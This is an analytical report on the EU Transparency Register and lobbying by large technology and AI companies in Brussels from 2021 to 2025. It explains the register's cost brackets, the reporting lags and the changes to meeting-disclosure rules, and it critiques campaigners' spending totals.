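# What the EU Transparency Register shows about AI companies' lobbying in Brussels, 2021–2025

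## What does the Transparency Register record, and how far can its figures be trusted?

The Transparency Register is the European Union's public database of lobbyists. Companies, trade associations, consultancies, charities and others that try to influence EU policy use it to declare their interests, their lobbying staff and their approximate yearly lobbying costs. The European Parliament and the European Commission opened it in 2011, and the Council of the EU joined as a full partner in 2021. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national government ministers, amend and adopt them. The register held 17,269 organisations in late April 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

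Published figures for what Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral spend on lobbying in Brussels generally come from the EU Transparency Register, where companies write their own entries. Commission officials separately record their meetings with lobbyists, and the two records contain different kinds of errors.

### Who has to register

The current rules come from the European Parliament, Council of the EU and European Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), whose full title refers to a "mandatory transparency register". The word "mandatory" is slightly odd because the agreement places no general legal duty on lobbyists to register. It binds the three institutions to refuse certain contacts to anyone who has not registered. The Transparency Register's *Guidelines* for applicants describe registration as "voluntary".

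In practice, a large company has little choice but to register. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), a presentation by three officials who help run the register, lists the kinds of access that require registration. Commissioners, their private offices (known as cabinets) and all Commission managers may meet only registered lobbyists. Lobbyists must also register to get a Parliament pass, to speak at a Parliament hearing and, since 2025, to meet Parliament's managers. At the Council, an unregistered lobbyist cannot meet the secretary-general or the directors-general, who head the departments of its permanent administration.

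The agreement defines lobbying broadly, as any activity meant to influence EU policy, including position papers, commissioned research and public campaigns. It exempts some activities that matter to technology companies: legal advice on complying with existing law, submissions in a competition case, and answers to an institution's specific request for data or expertise.

### Costs, in brackets and a year or two late

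A company that lobbies on its own behalf estimates its yearly lobbying costs and picks one of 33 cost brackets. The brackets widen as the sums grow:

| Yearly lobbying costs | Width of each cost bracket |
|---|---|
| Under €100,000 | Four brackets of €10,000 to €50,000 |
| €100,000 to €999,999 | €100,000 |
| €1,000,000 to €2,999,999 | €250,000 |
| €3,000,000 to €6,999,999 | €500,000 |
| €7,000,000 to €9,999,999 | €1,000,000 |
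| €10,000,000 and above | No upper limit |

The scale of cost brackets ends at €10 million, so a declaration in the top bracket is only a minimum. A company could increase its spending from €10 million to €25 million without changing bracket. Lower down, the brackets distort smaller changes. A rise from €6.99 million to €7.01 million looks like a rise of half a million euros to anyone comparing the lower ends of the brackets, while a rise from €7.1 million to €7.9 million does not show at all.

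The figures are also old. Each declaration covers the most recent financial year for which the company had closed its accounts when it registered or made its annual update. For example, if a company's financial year is the calendar year and it updates every December, its entry in November 2025 will still show its spending for 2023, unless it has chosen to revise the figure sooner. Because companies update at different times of the year, two entries read on the same day may cover different years. A newly founded company with no closed financial year can omit the figure for up to 24 months.

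Readers can easily miss this lag, as Apple's figures show. In September 2023, *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*, from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels research and campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, correctly reported that Apple had doubled its lobbying costs from €3.5 million in 2020 to €7 million in 2022. But the group's press release also described growth across the industry "since 2021", the year of its previous study, so a reader could easily think Apple's costs had doubled between 2021 and 2023. The €7 million is also the lower end of a bracket that runs to €7,999,999.

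### Headcount, full-time equivalents and passes

The register holds three counts of a company's lobbyists. One is headcount, which includes everyone who does any lobbying for the company, paid or unpaid, including interns and outside consultants. Another is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which adjusts headcount for the time each person spends lobbying. In the Transparency Register's own example, three employees lobby for 40, 20 and 10 hours a week, which in a 40-hour week is 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75 FTE. Companies assign each person to one of five steps, from 10% to 100% of full time, so the result is approximate.

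The register separately counts people with passes to enter the Parliament's buildings. Parliament issues 6,000 to 7,000 passes a year, and the holders' names appear in the register automatically. Everyone with a pass must be included in the headcount, but a pass holder may lobby for only a few hours a week, and a full-time lobbyist who deals only with the Commission may have no pass.

FTE is the best of the three for comparing companies. However, it is hard to combine with the cost figure, because companies declare their current staff alongside their costs for a past year. Dividing costs by FTE to get "spending per lobbyist" can mix two different years, and the result may be far off for a company that is hiring quickly.

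### What the declared costs leave out

The estimate of lobbying costs is supposed to include salaries, a share of office costs, events, advertising aimed at policy, travel and fees to consultancies. It should also include membership fees in proportion to lobbying, so if a trade association spends 60% of its time on EU lobbying, its members should declare 60% of their fees. Consultancies also declare the fees their clients pay them as revenue, which the rules allow, so adding clients' costs to consultancies' revenue counts those fees twice.

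Some lobbying money can still be hard to trace in the register. A trade association reports its own costs in its own entry, and the fee a company pays is a poor guide to how far it steers the association's work. Think tanks usually register as not representing commercial interests, and then must name a funder only if the contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of their budget. A think tank with a budget of €5 million could therefore take €500,000 from a technology company without naming it. The company should list the organisations it sponsors as part of its lobbying, but it need not state how much it gives each one.

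Lobbying of national governments is a larger gap. The definition of lobbying applies wherever it takes place, so a meeting in Berlin about a coming vote in the Council arguably belongs in a company's cost estimate. But the agreement does not oblige German ministries to turn away unregistered companies or to publish the meeting. Some countries have registers with their own rules. An EU-wide directive is under negotiation, but the governments' position of 2 December, announced in the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026), would limit it to lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries. It would not cover an American company lobbying the French government on its own behalf.

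The register also doesn't separate spending on AI lobbying from spending on other subjects. A company lists the laws it is trying to influence and declares a single sum for all of them. A corporate group should register only once, with its subsidiaries included, so an AI laboratory inside a larger company has no figure of its own. Consultancies give slightly more detail, since they must list the laws they work on for each client and the revenue from that client, but they report only one revenue bracket per client, however many laws are listed.

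### Who checks, and what happens to a company that gets it wrong

A joint Secretariat of officials from the three institutions checks the entries. In 2022 it had the equivalent of ten full-time staff for more than 12,000 registrants. It examines every new application and may ask any registrant to show how it calculated its figures. Navarro and colleagues report that the Secretariat checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries in 2024. In 2025, up to mid-November, it checked over 6,000 new applications but just over 1,800 existing entries. The increase in new applications seems to have drawn its attention away from existing registrants.

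The penalties are weak. The Secretariat can remove an entry and, in serious cases, bar the lobbyist from registering again for up to two years. It cannot impose fines, because the agreement behind the register is not a law. The European Court of Auditors examined the register's work from 2019 to 2022 and found that the Secretariat had removed an average of 990 lobbyists a year, nearly all of them after routine checks or missed updates. Only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation, and one of those lobbyists received a ban. Germany's lobbying law allows fines of up to €50,000.

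A company that understates its costs runs little risk. Under the agreement, the Secretariat must close a complaint that is mainly about inaccurate information if the company corrects its entry within 20 working days. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Secretariat's failure to investigate meaningfully, according to the auditors' press release, republished by CDE Almería. The consumer group BEUC writes in *The Transparency Register* that the register "is as accurate as registrants decide it to be." The auditors found duplicate entries, inconsistent financial data and blank mandatory fields.

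The auditors complained that the Secretariat had no rules of procedure, but the Transparency Register's *Documents* page has included them since August 2026. The cost figures are still the companies' own estimates. For a large, closely watched company, they are probably good enough to show the order of magnitude. Most of the gaps would make the declared sum too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

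### Why the meetings data break at the end of 2024

Until the end of 2024, only commissioners, their cabinets and the Commission's directors-general had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Good Lobby, a civil-society group, estimates that this covered around 400 people. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* of 4 December 2024 extended the duty to all Commission managers, down to heads of unit, from 1 January 2025. Kergueno (2025) estimates in *New data, more corporate access?* that this added some 1,100 officials, for a total of about 1,500.

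Transparency International EU counted 5,813 meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous term. By 27 April 2026 its count had reached 27,523, more than in the whole 2019–2024 term. Transparency International EU counts a meeting once for every organisation that attended, so the number of actual meetings is lower.

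A rise in published meetings between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show that lobbying grew. If a company met commissioners, cabinets and directors-general 20 times and heads of unit another 40 times in each year, its published Commission meetings would go from 20 to 60, because the old rules didn't require meetings with heads of unit to be published. The definition of a meeting may also have widened, since the new rules replace "bilateral encounter" with "encounter". A company's raw totals from before and after the change therefore can't be used to measure a trend. A fairer comparison would count only meetings with commissioners, cabinets and directors-general in both periods, which is possible because each record gives the official's name and function.

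The new rules do make each record more informative. Managers must publish minutes within two weeks, with the main points raised and the positions expressed. The minutes name the organisation but not the people it sent, so readers may be unable to tell a chief executive's visit from a junior lobbyist's. The rules still don't cover staff below head of unit or chance encounters, and when the auditors reported in 2024, the Commission did not count one-to-one phone calls or emails as meetings. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) note in *By invitation only* that the Commission's planned revision of its consultation rules also sets no registration or transparency requirements for targeted consultations such as "reality checks". Meetings about AI have also become harder to find, because the Commission stopped sorting meetings by topic in 2024 and researchers now have to search the subject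 lines.

### Parliament and the Council

Parliament's records also have a break, on 1 November 2023, when all members and their assistants had to start publishing scheduled meetings with lobbyists. Before that, only committee chairs and the members who steer a particular law through Parliament, known as rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, had to do so. Negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in December 2023, so for almost the whole negotiation most members did not have to disclose which lobbyists they met. Parliament's managers have had to disclose meetings only since 1 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament staff in positions of responsibility must disclose any meetings* (2025).

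MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists. They also keep uneven records of their meetings, and The Good Lobby complains that some entries give the subject only as an "exchange of views".

The Council discloses the least about meetings with lobbyists. The auditors found that its officials, even senior ones, have no duty to publish them. Member states have promised to publish the meetings of their EU ambassadors and deputy ambassadors, but only during their country's six-month Council presidency and the six months before it. At any other time, a company can lobby a national ambassador about an EU law without the meeting appearing in these records.

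### LobbyFacts and Integrity Watch EU

The official website shows each registrant's latest declaration, and older ones are on the EU's separate open-data portal. The auditors found that one lobbyist's history had disappeared from the website after the lobbyist lost its entry for missing an update and registered again under a new number. LobbyFacts, a site run by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, archives register entries and links them to published Commission meetings, so readers can follow one company over several years. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, but the site's figures are those the companies declared.

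Integrity Watch EU, run by Transparency International EU, is better for looking across all organisations at once. It is updated daily and covers meetings at both the Commission and the Parliament, and in May 2026 it added a section on the lobbyists themselves. Kergueno used it to show that 500 organisations accounted for 47% of Commission meetings in the current term, and that 84 of the 100 organisations with the most meetings represented corporate interests. Because it relies on the register's data, it lists Google as an Irish organisation, since registrants may give a subsidiary's address instead of their headquarters. It cannot offer the same overview of Parliament meetings, because only slightly more than half of the members log organisations under their registered names.

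## What have the six companies declared?

Google, Meta and Microsoft each declare lobbying costs of several million euros a year. Campaigners and journalists have followed their entries closely but have scrutinised OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral much less. The studies and news reports that give the large companies' costs don't give a cost bracket or staff count for any of the newer ones.

The table below shows the lower end of each cost bracket. The figures for 2021, 2023 and 2025 come from three studies by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They show the register as it stood when each study appeared, so the spending usually dates from a year or two earlier. A dash means "no figure found", not zero.

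| Company | Costs, 2021 study | Costs, September 2023 study | Costs, October 2025 study | Latest costs | FTE | Parliament passes, October 2025 | Published Commission meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | €5.75m | – | €4.5m | €5.5m (October 2026) | – | 16 | 35 (January–June 2025) |
| Meta | €5.5m | €8m | €10m or more | €10m or more (11 May 2026) | – | – | 27 (January–June 2025) |
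| Microsoft | €5.25m | €5m (by subtraction) | €7m | €7m (11 May 2026) | – | 11 | 36 (January–June 2025) |
| OpenAI | – | – | – | – | – | – | At least 1 in 2025 |
| Anthropic | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | Not yet founded | – | – | – | – | – | At least 3 in 2025 |

The figures for passes and meetings in early 2025 come from Marinescu (2025), *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, a newspaper summary of the October 2025 study. The summary gives the number of full-time lobbyists for the whole digital industry but not for individual companies, so the FTE column is empty.

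### Google: down, then up again

In 2021 Google declared €5.75 million, more than any other company. By October 2025 its figure had fallen to €4.5 million, tying it with the chipmaker Qualcomm for fifth place among digital companies, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. It is unclear when the figure fell. Corporate Europe Observatory listed Google among the ten biggest digital spenders in September 2023, but its press release didn't give Google's sum.

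The low figure for 2025 doesn't look like a reporting mistake. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, puts the 2025 spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million. The lower ends of the five companies' brackets add up to €35.5 million when Google's is €4.5 million.

Google's declared costs have since risen. *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, 2026) compares the entries of 11 May 2026 with those of a year earlier and finds Google up by €1 million. That would put Google at €5.5 million, which matches the €5.5 million to €6 million bracket in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), a Swedish article about a Financial Times analysis. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) still has Google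 at €4.5 million in October 2026, but that figure is probably from the previous declaration.

The €1 million figure is approximate. Google moved from the €4.5–5 million bracket to the €5.5–6 million bracket, so its spending could have grown by anywhere between about €500,000 and almost €1.5 million.

Comparing 2021 with 2026 is even harder, because Google's 2021 figure of €5.75 million is not a boundary on the register's current scale and presumably comes from an older one with narrower brackets. A company that spent €5.75 million in both years would now appear at €5.5 million, so Google may be spending about as much as it did in 2021, without adjusting for inflation. The evidence doesn't support steady growth at Google, though its competitors' budgets have grown a lot.

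### Meta: growth up to the top of the scale

Meta's declared costs have risen at every count. They were €5.5 million in the 2021 study, €8 million in the 2023 study and €10 million by October 2025, the largest lobbying budget of any single company in the register. LobbyControl reports an increase of €5.75 million since May 2020, which implies a starting point of €4.25 million.

The register can't show whether Meta's spending has grown since, because the company was still in the open-ended top bracket in May 2026. Kitson describes the spending as "close to €10 million", but €10 million is the bracket's minimum. For the same reason, the widely reported increase of €2 million between 2023 and 2025 could be too low. The brackets show only that the increase was more than €1 million.

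Marinescu reports that Meta spends €1.5 million a year on consultancies, lobby groups, think tanks and similar bodies. Much of that should already be included in the €10 million.

Meta also focuses on the Parliament more than the other two large companies do. In the first half of 2025, it had more meetings with MEPs (63) and fewer with the Commission (27) than any other of the five largest American technology companies. Aura Salla, one of the MEPs who met these companies most often, is a former Meta lobbyist.

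A single meeting can cover several issues. In January 2026 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, met Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Irish Times' *Is Michael McGrath the EU’s Big Tech whisperer?* (2026) describes the meeting using emails the newspaper obtained through an access-to-documents request. Meta had McGrath try on its new smart glasses, and Kaplan complained about coming EU rules that will make batteries in such devices easier to replace. Afterwards Kaplan thanked McGrath for being willing to pass the complaint to the Commission's environment department, and McGrath asked for a note on the issue. McGrath also wanted Meta to reconsider its ban on political adverts, and welcomed Kaplan's willingness to do so.

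All of this counts as one meeting in Meta's total. The commissioner was not responsible for the battery rules, so a researcher who looked only at the environment department's meetings would have missed the conversation. The same newspaper found that McGrath had held slightly more meetings with American technology and AI companies than Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital rules. Kaplan had told senior Irish government figures that McGrath was the only person in the Commission with whom Meta could get "traction".

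### Microsoft: a rise since 2023

Microsoft declared €5.25 million in 2021 and €7 million in 2025. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the 2025 figure was €2 million higher than two years before, which gives €5 million for 2023. The apparent dip between 2021 and 2023 probably also comes from the change of scale, since anything from €5 million to €5.49 million now counts as €5 million.

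Even allowing for the width of the brackets, Microsoft's spending must have grown by more than €1.5 million after 2023, and may have grown by almost €3 million. In May 2026 the company was still in the bracket that starts at €7 million, but its spending may have grown further within that bracket.

Microsoft was the only one of the three large companies to meet the Commission more often than MEPs in the first half of 2025, by 36 meetings to 34. Some of its lobbying concerns the physical infrastructure for AI. LobbyControl cites an email in which Microsoft told the Commission that faster permits were a "strategic priority". The EU was then preparing to loosen its environmental permitting rules for data centres. The €7 million Microsoft declared covers its lobbying on both this subject and the AI Act, without separating the two.

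### OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral: meetings without budgets

We found no registration date, first or latest cost bracket, or staff figure for the three newer companies. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) attributes part of the industry's higher spending to their recent arrival in Brussels. This suggests that all three were in the register by October 2025, but it doesn't show how much any of them spends. LobbyControl's 2026 report doesn't discuss them. It covers only organisations that declare at least €1 million and names only some of the 23 technology companies and associations above that threshold, so their absence doesn't show that they spend less than €1 million.

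Mistral, founded only in April 2023, may also have had no costs to declare at first, because of the exemption for new companies.

The meetings are better documented. In September 2025 OpenAI spoke to the office of Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets*, the company said it had difficulty competing with "entrenched companies" in digital markets and urged regulators to stay vigilant. Those companies presumably include some of the other firms in the table. A total for the technology industry would count this meeting together with Google's and Microsoft's, even though OpenAI was asking the Commission to watch its larger rivals.

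OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also met McGrath in San Francisco in April 2026, the Irish Times reports. McGrath is drafting a law on addictive design and other manipulative practices online and is also responsible for data protection. OpenAI therefore had several possible reasons to see him, and a log entry with a vague subject line would not show which one applied.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, head of DG Connect, the Commission's department for digital policy, just over two months after the company was founded. The company had 22 employees at the time. In January 2024 Verheecke asked DG Connect to disclose all its meetings with Mistral and received a list (*List of meetings with Mistral AI*). Such requests were then often the only way to learn about meetings with officials below the director-general.

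At least three commissioners or their staff met Mistral in 2025. Pouré, in *Meetings with Mistral AI*, asked the Commission that November for documents about them:

- On 21 March, Mistral met Stéphane Séjourné, who is responsible for industrial strategy.
- On 10 October, it met McGrath. The released files include a request for a one-to-one meeting in connection with a digital summit in Tallinn, so this may have been a conversation on the margins of a conference.
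- On 16 October, it met Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research and start-ups.

All three meetings were about a commissioner's portfolio rather than a particular law, and none of the three commissioners was in charge of the AI Act. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has also met Ribera. They discussed whether AI companies could get enough electricity and good data, according to MLex's *To compete in AI requires energy and data access*. A company like Mistral may ask the Commission for resources as well as lighter rules, and the number of meetings doesn't show which it asked for.

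### Why Google has both 302 meetings and 381

In an analysis published in October 2026, the Financial Times matched the Transparency Register against Commission and Parliament meeting records. It found that Google and its subsidiaries had held 302 meetings since the European elections of June 2024, while Apple had held 257 and Amazon 239. Each had held more than any European company, including Airbus, Volkswagen and TotalEnergies. Andersen's account doesn't include totals for Meta or Microsoft.

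The environmental group WWF had more meetings than Google, with 431, and Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, had 410. Andersen adds that environmental groups have still struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy, so many meetings do not guarantee success.

At least 22 of Google's 302 meetings, or about 7%, concerned the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Among other things, the package would give companies more room to use personal data to train AI models. Google also discussed cloud services and children's safety online, so 302 is not a count of its meetings about AI.

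An older count gives Google 381 meetings and Meta 235, from 2014 to February 2025. It might seem odd that Google's total was higher then than it is now, but the two counts measure different things:

| | Older count | Financial Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2014 to February 2025 | June 2024 to about September 2026 |
| Institutions | Commission | Commission and Parliament |
| Commission officials covered | Almost entirely the top 400 or so | About 1,500 from January 2025 |
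| Google's meetings | 381 | 302 |

The older count works out at about 37 meetings a year and the newer one at about 130, but they cover different kinds of meetings, so the difference doesn't show that Google now lobbies more than three times as hard. In the first half of 2025, Google had 35 meetings with the Commission and 47 with MEPs. The older method would have left out all 47 MEP meetings and any of the 35 Commission meetings that involved only lower-ranking managers.

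The two totals also can't be added together, because both cover the period from June 2024 to February 2025. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of meetings Google had with Parliament, because most of the 381 took place before the newer count began.

The Financial Times calls its figures estimates. It found errors and gaps in the meeting records and checked part of the material by hand. The Parliament's records are weaker. MEPs have logged about 29,000 meetings with organisations that aren't in the register, and the inconsistent naming that Kergueno describes can make a search undercount a registered company's meetings. Given these gaps, the difference between Google's 302 meetings and Apple's 257 is probably meaningful, but a difference of five or ten would not be.

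Even meeting counts for the same six months need care. Marinescu's Commission figures for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta add up to 170, but the total for the five is 146, probably because several of the companies sometimes attended the same meeting. Each company's figure is still usable, but it may include large group meetings as well as private talks with a commissioner.

### Large and new companies compared

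Among the three large companies, declared spending is only loosely related to the number of meetings. According to the October 2025 study, Meta declared more than twice as much as Google, but in the first half of 2025 it had 90 meetings with the Commission and MEPs combined, compared with Google's 82. Microsoft declared €2.5 million more than Google but had only 70 meetings. Declared costs also include advertising, events and research, so they need not rise in proportion to meetings.

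The newer companies can be compared only by their meetings, and only roughly. Kitson cites the Dutch trade publication Emerce, which analysed Commission meetings from 2025 to September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most meetings, along with Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. Registered American companies averaged 5.5 meetings, compared with 2.4 for European ones.

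The list is not a full ranking. It omits Google and Amazon, apparently because their register entries give European addresses, although it includes Meta, whose entry does too. Kitson also gives no number of meetings for OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, the list is good evidence that both companies quickly gained the kind of regular access to the Commission that much older companies have. The European companies with the most meetings are Airbus, Volkswagen, TotalEnergies and BMW, not Mistral. Mistral's meetings with commissioners show that it can reach senior people, but not that it does so as often as the American companies.

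Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million on US federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). If their lobbying is expanding as quickly in Brussels, the register probably won't show the increase in their 2026 costs until 2027 at the earliest.

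## How did campaigners arrive at €151 million a year, and what does it mean?

In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. They added up what 733 companies and trade associations declare in the Transparency Register. The total covers these organisations' EU lobbying on every subject, and the ten largest spenders account for about a third of it.

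### From register entries to a total

The two groups have done this calculation three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021), in *The Lobby Network*, set out the method in an annex to the first study:

1. They searched the register for companies with an interest in "digital economy and society", which gave them 1,277 names.
2. They kept the companies that sell digital technology or services, such as hardware, software and telecommunications. They dropped publishers, broadcasters and postal companies, and also consultancies, banks and investment firms without a special focus on the digital economy.
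3. They added companies that the search had missed, using a Forbes list of the top 100 digital companies and the membership lists of trade associations such as DigitalEurope.
4. For each organisation they took the lower end of its cost bracket. The lowest bracket starts at zero, so there they used the midpoint, €5,000.
5. They added up the results.

*Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a news report on the 2025 study, describes the same treatment of the brackets.

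Taking the lower end of each bracket makes the total too low, and the error is proportionally largest for small companies. A company that spends €180,000 counts as €100,000, while one that spends €6.9 million counts as €6.5 million. In 2021 three-quarters of the companies had budgets below €200,000, so this probably matters quite a lot. The €5,000 midpoint used for the lowest bracket has little effect, because even if all 733 organisations were in that bracket, they would add less than €4 million.

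The total also excludes spending by banks, carmakers and publishers, which lobby on digital laws too. It leaves out consultancies as well, but that is easier to defend because their clients are supposed to include the fees in their own declared costs. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together pay consultancies more than €9 million a year, according to a Computerworld España article that quotes the 2025 study at length. MINCOM, Cuba's communications ministry, republished the article.

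Other choices raise the total. The method counts a digital company's whole lobbying budget, including any lobbying on tax, packaging or labour law. It also counts some membership fees twice, once in the company's declared costs and again when an association such as DigitalEurope spends the money. The annex describes no deduction for this double counting.

Bank and colleagues call their result "a conservative estimate". That is a fair description of how they handled the spending brackets, but the total could still be too high or too low as an estimate of the money spent on influencing digital policy.

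### Where the growth came from

| | 2021 study | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total declared costs | €97m | €113m | €151m |
| Organisations | 612 | 651 (later given as 565) | 733 |
| Ten largest spenders | €32m | €40m | €49m |
| Everyone else | €65m | €73m | €102m |
| Share of the ten largest | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Lobbyists (FTE) | – | 699 | 890 |

The total rose by 16.5% between the first two studies and by 33.6% between the second and third. The ten largest spenders account for only €9 million of the latest €38 million increase. Their spending grew by a little over 22%, while everyone else's grew by about 40%.

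The makeup of the top ten also changed. The 2021 list contained only companies, but according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*, the 2025 list included DigitalEurope, a trade association.

The total may have risen because the typical digital company started spending more or because more companies started declaring. The answer depends heavily on how many organisations were in the 2023 study, and the two groups have given different numbers. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in its 2023 press release that the analysis "documents a total of 651 companies and business associations". MINCOM quotes the 2025 study as giving a figure of 565 for two years earlier.

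| Organisations in 2023 | Rise in number by 2025 | Average in 2023 | Average in 2025 | Rise in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 651 | 13% | €174,000 | €206,000 | 19% |
| 565 | 30% | €200,000 | €206,000 | 3% |

If the starting count was 651 organisations, the average budget grew slightly faster than the number of organisations, but if it was 565, nearly all the growth in the combined budget came from organisations new to the list.

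The lower number, 565, is probably the better one to use. In 2021 the published count of 612 included 84 companies that weren't in the register, so they had no declared costs, and 69 companies from other sectors, such as Bayer and Bosch, whose costs the study left out of the total. The gap between 651 and 565 is 86, so the 2023 count may well have included a similar group of unregistered companies. Counting such companies makes the average too low.

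The same correction for 2021 leaves 459 organisations, if the 84 and the 69 don't overlap, and an average of about €211,000. The three averages would then be €211,000, €200,000 and €206,000, almost no change in four years.

The average can stay this flat even when established companies spend more, because newcomers tend to be small and pull it down. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon raised its declared costs by more than €4.2 million and DigitalEurope by more than €1.2 million, and Meta and Microsoft also spent more. A better test would compare only the organisations that were in the register in both years. LobbyFacts has the data for that, but the published totals don't show those organisations separately.

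The 2025 study gives three reasons for the new registrations. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had set up in Brussels. Hundreds of companies had helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI, guidelines to help developers of such models comply with the AI Act. And since the Commission changed its transparency rules in December 2024, companies have had to register before meeting mid-level officials.

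Because of the rule change, the total can rise without any increase in lobbying. Suppose a software company had talked to heads of unit for years without registering. If it registered in early 2025 and declared €150,000, the industry total would rise by about €100,000, even though the company was doing nothing new. It is not known how much of the €38 million came about this way.

Inflation explains another part of the rise, as consumer prices in the euro area rose by about 8% between 2022 and 2024, the years that most entries in the last two studies probably cover. After inflation, the 33.6% rise is about 24%. If 565 is the right number for 2023, the average budget fell by about 5% in real terms.

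The earlier increase looks even smaller after inflation. Prices rose by about 11% between 2020 and 2022, which probably accounts for most of the 16.5% increase reported in 2023. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said at the time that Big Tech's presence had grown "exponentially", which is hard to reconcile with an increase of that size.

Staff numbers show the same pattern as spending. Full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff rose by 27%, from 699 to 890, but the average stayed at about 1.2 per organisation (there were 565 organisations in 2023). The 2025 study notes that the industry now has more full-time lobbyists than the Parliament has members (720). The 2021 study's figure of 1,452 lobbyists is apparently a headcount, so the lower FTE figures don't mean that the workforce later halved.

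### Three meetings a day

The 2025 study also counted meetings, but only those of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. From January to June 2025, these five companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament. 9to5Mac's *Apple spent $8M lobbying the EU last year and had 76 meetings* quotes the study's averages of 1.17 and 1.87 meetings per working day. These add up to 3.04, the source of the "three lobbying meetings a day" in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

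"Three a day" is the combined rate for five companies at two institutions. Each company attended about 82 meetings on average, or roughly one every day and a half. The count leaves out meetings held by the other 728 organisations in the €151 million total. It also cannot be compared with earlier years, because the 2025 disclosure rules were wider.

AI was the most common subject by a wide margin:

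| Subject | Commission meetings, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 58 |
| Data centres and cloud services | 23 |
| Digital Services Act (online content) | 17 |
| Digital Fairness Act (planned consumer law) | 16 |
| Digital Markets Act (competition) | 16 |

The study counted the meetings in which a subject was mentioned, so one meeting can count under several subjects. A meeting about a new data centre, for example, might appear under both AI and cloud services. AI came up in 58 of the 146 Commission meetings (40%), but it may not have been the main topic of all of them. That figure excludes the 232 meetings with MEPs. The method can also miss meetings whose records give only a vague subject.

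AI ranked first partly because the code of practice for general-purpose AI was in its last months of drafting, and the study describes intense lobbying over it. AI's lead over the second subject is large enough that a few misclassified meetings wouldn't change the order, but a count from another half-year could look quite different.

Across all lobbyists, digital policy accounts for a much smaller share of Commission meetings. Kergueno found that 492 meetings between December 2024 and early April 2025 mentioned digital issues, about 8% of all the meetings in the count.

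### €151 million, €343 million and €381.75 million

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also publish league tables of the biggest corporate lobbyists from every sector. These produce larger totals from far fewer organisations:

| | Digital industry study, October 2025 | League table, February 2025 | League table, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Digital only | All | All |
| Minimum declared costs | None | €1m | €1m |
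| Organisations | 733 | 162 | 173 |
| Total | €151m | €343m | €381.75m |

The February 2025 figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025). The two groups chose the €1 million minimum themselves. It does not determine who must disclose, and many registered organisations declare much less. The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) describes the cut-off correctly, but the year in its headline is less accurate, because some of the entries that the groups collected in May 2026 will still have covered 2024.

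Tech accounts for €73 million of the 2026 total, from 23 companies and associations. That figure leaves out about 700 smaller organisations, so the drop from the €151 million of eight months earlier does not show that the industry halved its lobbying.

Among these largest spenders, the growth comes from bigger budgets. LobbyControl reports that the number of tech organisations spending more than €1 million has not increased since 2020, while their combined spending has risen by 57.8%, well above inflation. The two sets of figures are compatible because the largest companies have raised their budgets a lot over six years, and many small organisations have joined the register more recently.

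The league-table total rose 11%, from €343 million to €381.75 million, partly because the later total includes organisations that had newly passed €1 million. The 2026 report also compares what its 173 organisations declared with what the same organisations declared a year before. That is a better measure of growth, and it shows a rise of 7.8%.

Even this method is biased towards showing growth, because the groups chose the organisations by their latest budgets. The comparison includes a company whose budget rose from €900,000 to €1.2 million but excludes one whose budget fell from €1.2 million to €900,000.

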